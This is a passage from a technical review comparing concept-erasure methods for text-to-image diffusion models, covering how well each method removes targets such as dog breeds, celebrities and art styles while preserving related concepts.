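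NLCE's scores rise from under 80% with one breed erased to 91.90% with ten, probably because its version for several targets edits a prompt only if the prompt names or resembles one of them. Most prompts for other breeds would then run on the unedited model, so the higher scores may come more from this check than from the step that restores neighbors.

The retained score also averages over all the other breeds, most of which don't look much like a retriever. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) had already ranked the closest classes for targets among dogs, flowers and birds. For the black tern, the list starts with Forster's tern and the long-tailed jaeger. Reporting separate scores for the closest breeds would show whether the damage falls mainly on them.

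### Methods missing from the thirteen

Wang and colleagues compare thirteen methods, but not SPEED, AdaVD, SPM, MACE or any method that uses a mask. Shi and colleagues cover most of the methods missing there, but not SPEED. Their breed test has no indirect prompts.

Newer tests of SPEED use concepts from the target's category without choosing the closest ones. When Sun and colleagues erased ten celebrities, SPEED kept 96.52% of the others recognizable and MACE kept 96.72%. With 50 erased, SPEED kept 95.07% and MACE kept 93.23%. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* also uses fixed lists to compare SPEED with UCE, RECE, ESD and Concept Ablation, with 100 retained concepts each for celebrities, styles, and objects or characters.

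Zhou and colleagues report results for SPM on Stable Diffusion 3. Snoopy's CLIP score fell only from 28.48 to 28.43 after erasure, so SPM had removed almost nothing. Mickey's CLIP score stayed the same, but his FID was 31.18. As with the dog breeds, the images may have changed for reasons unrelated to erasure.

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* tests MACE more strictly. It erased four celebrities and four artists' styles, then checked 50 other concepts of each kind, such as Will Smith when the target was Barack Obama. No method could use these concepts during the edit, and methods that need a retain set received only the anchor. The test therefore measures how well each method protects people and styles outside its retain set. It excludes methods with removable modules, such as CPE.

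The paper's own method, PPAA, fine-tunes the key and value matrices until the target's similarity to its original version falls below a set limit, while keeping part of its similarity to the anchor. Measured by CMMD, it achieved a better balance than MACE, UCE, ESD and STEREO on both celebrities and styles. CMMD measures how much the images changed, but not whether Will Smith was still recognizable.

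In a small test on FLUX, ESD removed the targets completely, while PPAA left 1% of them recognizable and UCE left a third. However, ESD had a CMMD of 1,512, compared with 240 for PPAA and 268 for UCE. ESD's high CMMD is consistent with the heavy damage that Wang and colleagues found on the same family of models.

Two of PPAA's losses keep the model's response to the anchor and to the empty prompt unchanged. In an ablation without these losses, other concepts in the target's category changed more, even though neither loss explicitly includes those concepts.
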